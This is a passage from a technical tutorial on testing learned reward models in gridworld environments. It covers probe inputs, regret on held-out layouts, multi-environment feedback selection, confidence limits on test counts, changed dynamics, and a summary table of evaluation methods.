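| Remove the goal in front of the agent | Falls to the level of floor | The model rewards the corner, whatever is there |
| Put a goal in front of the agent in mid-room | Rises to the level of the goal | The model has memorised the goal's location |
| Replace the lava in front of the agent with floor | Rises to the level of floor | The model penalises the position, not the lava |
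| Add a second goal far away | Barely changes | The model counts visible goals |

The full-grid encoding of a state is the same whether or not there is a goal under the agent, so a model that scores only the current state can't pass a version of the first test in which the agent stands in the corner.

### Testing on changed layouts

Hand-made inputs test one output at a time. To find out whether the whole model works elsewhere, one can build new layouts in which people would still want the same things, plan on the learned reward in each of them, and measure the loss. The standard measure is regret:

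$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_k(\pi^*_k) - J_k(\hat\pi_k)\right)$$

In layout $k$, $\pi^*_k$ is the best policy under the true reward, $\hat\pi_k$ is the best policy under the learned one, and $J_k$ is the true expected return. A regret of zero means that the learned reward leads to optimal behaviour in all $K$ layouts.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They prove that even unlimited feedback from one layout can leave the reward ambiguous. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as whether the agent is on lava. Comparing two trajectories gives information only about the features in which they differ. In a layout without lava, trajectories can't differ in that feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight.

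The running example has a similar gap. The goal is always in the bottom right corner, so a preference for the goal and a preference for that corner explain all the feedback equally well. A few comparisons with the goal somewhere else could tell these two preferences apart, while even ten thousand more on the same grid would not.

In one of their experiments, Larian and colleagues generated 50 MiniGrid layouts with lava and held 10 back for testing. The true reward was the same in all of them:

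| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | −1 |
| Agent on lava | −8 |
| Agent next to lava | −2 |
| Each step | −0.05 |

One study compared two ways of selecting the same amount of feedback. The first picked feedback at random from the available layouts. The second chose layouts that give information about different features, then chose informative feedback within them. The second method reached near-zero regret on the held-out layouts for every type of feedback, while random selection left some regret for every type. The second method needed only a few layouts, from an average of 5.5 for demonstrations to 12 for emergency stops.

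Random comparisons did worse than random stops in the lava worlds because two random trajectories rarely differ in their contact with lava. Stops, by contrast, tend to come just before the agent enters it. A model trained on random comparisons may therefore need extra tests near hazards.

The results are probably optimistic for neural reward models. Larian and colleagues gave the learner the four features that make up the true reward, so it only had to find their weights. A neural network that works from the raw grid can also learn to reward an invisible goal or a particular corner, which their learner could not do because it had no feature for either.

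The number of test layouts also limits what a good result proves. If a model succeeds in all of 10 random layouts, a failure rate of up to 26% is still compatible with the result at the 95% level. With 50 layouts, the limit falls to 6%. Planning on a small grid takes so little compute that testing hundreds of layouts is realistic, but they have to vary in the respects that matter. If the goal is always in the same corner, even a thousand layouts can't show whether the model rewards the goal or the corner.

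Another useful test is to change how the world responds to actions. Baur and colleagues kept their reward models fixed, made the agent's moves in the cliff world increasingly random, and trained new agents. Those trained on rewards from all four feedback types together lost performance more slowly than those trained on rewards from a single type. In the earlier model that gives lava 0, the missing penalty has no effect on the best policy as long as every move works. Once the agent can slip, a penalty of −1 makes a detour away from lava worthwhile, and an agent trained without the penalty will take too much risk.

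### Choosing a test

Written predictions and hand-made inputs are good first tests because they take little effort and don't require a true reward. Planning with the model should come next, before anyone trains an agent on it, because only planning shows which remaining errors change behaviour.

| Test | Error it catches | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Written predictions | Missing preferences and false peaks | Rankings written before anyone sees the map, and an untrained network as a baseline |
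| EPIC distance | Differences from the true reward other than shaping, scale and shifts | A true reward and a chosen distribution of transitions |
| STARC distance | Differences that change the ranking of policies | A true reward and the environment's dynamics |
| Planning on the learned reward | Loops, early endings and values mistaken for rewards | The dynamics, and a true reward or people to judge the trajectories |
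| Same position, different history | Preferences that the input can't express | The model's complete input |
| Saliency or tile replacement | Reliance on irrelevant parts of the input | Gradients, or many extra queries |
| Hand-made inputs | Correct outputs for the wrong reason | A specific suspicion to test |
| Changed layouts | Rules that work only where the model was trained | Varied layouts in which people want the same things |
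| Changed dynamics | Missing penalties that matter only when actions go wrong | An adjustable environment and a new plan for each setting |
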